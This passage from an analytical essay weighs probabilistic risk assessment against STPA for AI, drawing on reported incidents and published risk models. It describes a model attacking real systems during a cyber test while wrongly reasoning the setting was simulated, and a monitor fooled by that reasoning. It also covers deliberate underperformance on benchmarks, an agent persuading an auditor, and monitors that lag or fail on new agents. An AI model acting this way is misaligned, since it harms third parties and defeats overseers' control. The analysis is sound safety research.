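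Analysts could have listed several of these causes beforehand with either method. An open connection and a lack of live monitoring are obvious hazards for a test that is supposed to be sealed. The model's part was less obvious, although Anthropic had reported milder forms of both biased reasoning and reckless persistence in earlier models. But the company's tests before release had never included a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

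STPA's questions about what a controller believes would probably have brought analysts closer to finding that combination. A fault tree analyst who looked for the immediate causes of "Model attacks a real system" might also have found it. Both judgments are made in hindsight, and nobody appears to have applied either method to these tests in advance.

It would have been harder to foresee that the same faulty argument could mislead both a model and its monitor. Anthropic checked whether one of its own monitoring systems, based on another Claude model, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

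In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because Claude's reasoning so often referred to a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have relied on the model's stated beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under the July explanation, nearly all the blame would have fallen on C, and an engineer who accepted it might have repaired the connection and left the model unchanged.

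### Training decisions and new versions

Vesely and colleagues argue that a plant's failure records already include the effects of its management. Test results for an AI model likewise include the effects of its developer's decisions, but only on behavior that the tests bring out. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made two versions. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse in tests of its behavior, but within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and later called the decision a mistake.

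This is the kind of decision that the SAM framework describes. With AI, the analyst can sometimes measure the effect directly. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with more exercises of this sort. Its average score for biased reasoning was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. A plant manager cannot run the same plant twice, with and without good maintenance, so for this one kind of organizational influence, the practitioners' reply may be stronger for AI than for a chemical plant. However, Anthropic made the comparison only after the incidents and had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before then.

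The experiment doesn't cover decisions outside the training process. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms. An analyst could estimate how often this happens, as with maintenance at a plant, but only with access to the company's records.

The last reply is that users must update a PRA when its assumptions no longer hold. Salako and Muhammad apply the same condition to their own results, which are valid only until the software or its surroundings change significantly. Supporting a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 demands. If the developer replaces the model every three months, users need more than 300 demands a day to finish before the next replacement. A busy service can manage that, but not the far longer tests that smaller probabilities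 need.

Assessors can carry evidence over from an old version if they assume that the new one is no worse. That assumption failed in Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents. The share of runs with a severely harmful action rose from 22 percent for Opus 4.7 to 39 percent for the later Opus 4.8 and 82 percent for Mythos 5, then fell to 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. An assessor who used the figure for Opus 4.8 to predict Mythos 5 would have underestimated the share by a factor of about two.

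Updating a PRA for AI therefore means measuring the model's behavior again for each version and checking before each test that the connection is closed. Anthropic has added three scenarios based on that summer's incidents to its standard pre-release tests. It expects that its tests still have other gaps.

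## Do published models of AI risk meet the objections?

In 2025 several groups published probabilistic methods for estimating the harm that AI could cause. The methods mostly cover people misusing AI or companies losing control of it, but like PRA, they trace scenarios step by step and estimate how likely each one is.

### From a scenario to a sum of money

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organization that studies how to manage AI risks, describe a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The same group applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

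Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios by combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, and they keep nine realistic ones, most of which have happened before. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company and demands a ransom for its data. Murray and colleagues admit that this selection favors familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking on its own.

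The second step is to break the scenario down. The expected damage in a year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

To estimate P(success), the analyst works backward from a successful attack to the steps it requires and combines them with AND and OR gates, much as in a fault tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics, and include getting into the network and moving from one machine to others.

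Third, the analyst uses incident reports, crime statistics and expert review to estimate each quantity for attackers without useful AI. To test the review, the group gave one expert 12 probabilities, including three it had falsified, and he objected to all three.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make two attempts a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $5 million a year. If AI lets each group make three attempts and raises the success rate to 10 percent, the expected damage triples to $15 million.

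The fourth and fifth steps supply the figures for attackers with AI. The group links each quantity to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is based on 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts imagine an AI model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimate how likely attackers who use it are to succeed at each step of the attack. They give a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in the range, then discuss and revise their answers.

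In the last step, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many times and calculates the annual damage each time. The resulting spread can support a statement such as "There is a 10 percent chance that damage will exceed $1 billion." In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased the modeled expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

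These scenarios include people's choices and don't require any component to fail. Some attacks succeed because the AI does exactly what the attacker asks. The method therefore meets the objection that probabilistic models can represent only component failures.

### Steps that succeed together

It also partly answers the charge of assuming independence. Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has succeeded. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any step 90 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 percent of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50 percent. For an attack with three steps, there are three possible answers:

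- treating the steps as independent: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125
- considering only whether the previous step succeeded: 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.34
- considering all previous steps: 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365

The group's question therefore removes most of the error if the experts actually raise their estimates from 0.5 to 0.82. If they take success at one step to mean that all earlier steps succeeded, the question removes all of the error.

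Murray and colleagues assume that alternative routes to the same goal are independent unless the routes share a step. With the same attackers and two one-step routes, that assumption gives a 75 percent chance that at least one route works. The correct figure is 59 percent, because an unskilled attacker will probably fail at both. Each scenario specifies the type of attacker, which should reduce both overestimates like this one and underestimates.

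A more serious omission is the routes that nobody has thought of. Models of this kind can include a "leak" term, an allowance for causes outside the model, much as a beta factor allows for shared causes that nobody has named. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity, although they don't claim to have found every route. If two known routes each succeed 1 percent of the time and the unknown ones add another 3 percent, the model will give a risk of 2 percent when the true risk is 5 percent.

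Murray and colleagues also identify a shared cause that could affect every scenario. The benchmark score may understate what the AI can do, because testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI deliberately did badly. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 20 percent chance of success at the measured level of ability and 60 percent at the true level. The attack's chance of success is then 0.216 instead of 0.008. Even a 10 percent chance that the score is this misleading raises the overall estimate to about 0.029, and three-quarters of that comes from the case where the score is wrong. Murray and colleagues expect this uncertainty to outweigh every other quantity in a model that includes it, but their own models treat the scores as accurate.

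### Where the estimates come from

The group invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They assessed only the small-company ransom scenario, which required 50 estimates from each of them, in two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the group prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In the ransom scenario, where human and AI estimates could be compared, the AI's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70 percent lower. Such differences compound when the risk model multiplies the quantities, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's. Nobody knows which was closer to the truth. One human expert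 gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and the AI sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model.

Leveson's complaint about invented numbers therefore still applies. The group's best answer is that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree, and let events prove the model wrong. For example, one of their models predicts that ransom attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice, though they warn that it would be hard to tell which AI model had caused it. Even so, this is a prediction made in advance, which defenders of PRA have seldom offered their critics.

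### Wider searches and combined methods

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, put more effort into finding hazards. Assessors work through a classification of an AI system's capabilities, specialized knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system, and record the assumptions behind each estimate. These steps prompt them to look for causes, which a fault tree's gates don't do. Murray and colleagues consider the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but potentially overwhelming.

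Wisakanto and colleagues express probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise figures. Murray and colleagues describe a suggested calculation that multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor knows each of these only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000. That range is as wide as the disagreements between teams assessing chemical plants, but readers of the AI assessment can see it.

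Wisakanto and colleagues accept much of the critics' case. They write that fault trees may be insufficient for AI, because engineers can't divide a model into parts with known failure rates and because the model may find new ways to fail. They compare assessing AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their method can include such behavior once an assessor has thought of it, but the bands don't show how the probability will change as the model does.

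*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), another SaferAI paper, recommends combining methods. Analysts could build scenarios with STPA, fault trees and event trees, then estimate their likelihood with Bayesian networks and structured expert judgment. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, because their behavior comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can check.

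SaferAI's own method doesn't yet follow all of this advice. Its six steps don't include STPA. Touzet and colleagues call for estimates that account for dependence, but the cyberattack models don't use copulas, a standard statistical tool for modeling dependence between quantities whose common cause is unknown.

### What the modelers say is missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts. Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote it, so some of its criticism comes from people who built the models.

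Jackson and colleagues write that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI model that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. But a risk model with n quantities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be linked, or 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. Experts would have to estimate each link with little data, and the added uncertainty could outweigh the benefit of including the links. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a case for models with fewer quantities.

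Most risk models also represent one attack against a fixed defense, whereas real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. No set of scenarios covers everything, so many of the totals are best read as lower bounds. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between two security measures, but it can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release, because the omitted scenarios might push the risk over the limit.

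The hardest problem is checking the risk models against events. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a risk model instead. For instance, researchers could measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers and compare the result with the experts' estimate. This would test some branches of the risk model but couldn't show whether any were missing.

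### STPA studies of AI companies

Other researchers have applied STPA to the companies that develop AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The outline covered an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak the company's code. Mylius asked how each command in the system could be unsafe, including commands from the team that can shut the agent down. In one scenario, the team delays a shutdown because managers want the research finished. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails and nobody checks. In a third, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless.

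These scenarios cover organizational, technical and human causes, as Leveson would expect. But Mylius started from an outline that was not meant to be complete, so adding to it doesn't show that STPA is better than another systematic method. Mylius doesn't claim that it is, and writes that other systematic approaches might find the same causes.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an imaginary but typical AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They first applied STECA, a method related to STPA that looks for gaps in early plans, to real companies' published safety policies and to relevant laws. They found about 50 incomplete or inconsistent points. For example, the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority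 to restrict it.

Their STPA analysis found that an order to stop the agent could come after the harm was done. They also used FRAM, Erik Hollnagel's method for finding harm that arises from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. They found, for example, that permissions, alert settings and review rules may all loosen over time because everyone is under the same pressure to work faster.

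Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees and event trees before they began. They argued that these methods trace harm to failed parts and miss interactions, but this misstates what a tree can represent. They also argued that the trees need a clear triggering event. This is a better reason, since people might lose control of a company's software gradually, with no obvious first event.

A tree could still include their main findings. Suppose a monitor recognizes 90 percent of harmful sessions but takes 30 minutes, the review delay that OpenAI has reported for its coding agents. If 40 percent of harmful sessions cause their damage within 30 minutes, the monitor can stop only 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of them. An analyst who used the 90 percent alone would put the chance of failure at 10 percent instead of 46 percent. The tree could also represent the gradual loosening of several safeguards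 as a shared basic event, like neglected maintenance at Bhopal.

Neither study includes an event-chain analysis of the same system, so neither shows that STPA finds more than PRA would. But both show that studying the organization reveals hazards that tests of the AI model alone would miss. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that their patterns occur in practice. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

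Carlucci and colleagues also decline to rank their hazards, because a ranking made without companies' internal data would look more precise than it was. They argue that quantitative modeling doesn't yet work for loss of control, since there is no standard way to break it into steps and no catastrophic case to learn from. That is a fair reason not to publish a probability, but a company still has to decide which hazard to fix first.

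### How long an estimate lasts

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the AI model GPT-6 Astra had, in every completed run, compromised the institute's hardest simulated network, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised.

An event tree might include a branch labeled "AI takes over a well-protected network". Suppose, for illustration, that the institute had tested an old and a new model ten times each, and that the old one always failed and the new one always succeeded. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record gives an estimated chance of success of 1/12 (8 percent) for the old model and 11/12 (92 percent) for the new one. Pooling all 20 runs to update the branch would give 50 percent, which is wrong for both models. More data usually improves an estimate for a valve, but here the old runs come from a different attacker.

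The new figure leaves out the AI model's safeguards, which attackers might first have to get past, and the staff of the targeted company, who might notice the attack and stop it. An analyst would need further branches for both to estimate the probability of a successful attack on a real company. But if the probabilities on those branches stay the same, the chance of a successful attack still rises elevenfold. The number of attackers may rise too, because a better chance of success makes an attack more attractive. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model this effect.

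Their method does offer a better way to update than pooling. The experts' estimates apply to a level of ability rather than to a particular model, so when a new model comes out, the analyst looks up the estimate for its benchmark score. This works only while the benchmark distinguishes between models. If an old and a new model both solved every task, they would get the same estimate, even if only the new one could take over the network. The group therefore chooses benchmarks that the best models are still far from completing. But GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. Once models solve nearly all of it, the group will need a harder benchmark and new expert estimates, which take up to a month of part-time work for each scenario.

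Jackson and colleagues recommend updating a risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, not only on fixed dates. The institute's result would clearly qualify. But an update after a test can't correct decisions people made between the model's release and the test.

An estimate for the coming year therefore has to include a forecast. Suppose the branch's probability is now 8 percent, and there is an even chance that a model with a 92 percent success rate will appear halfway through the year. If it appears, the average for the year is 50 percent, and if it doesn't, the average is 8 percent, so the forecast is 29 percent. A tree can represent this easily, but the estimate depends mainly on a guess about AI progress, and past attacks provide little evidence for that guess.

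Estimates for safeguards can go out of date just as suddenly. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company replaces its coding agent, the monitors are still tuned to the old one. A monitor that caught 90 percent of the old agent's harmful actions may catch a far smaller share of the new agent's, and a cautious analyst would assume it provides no protection until someone had tested it on the new agent.
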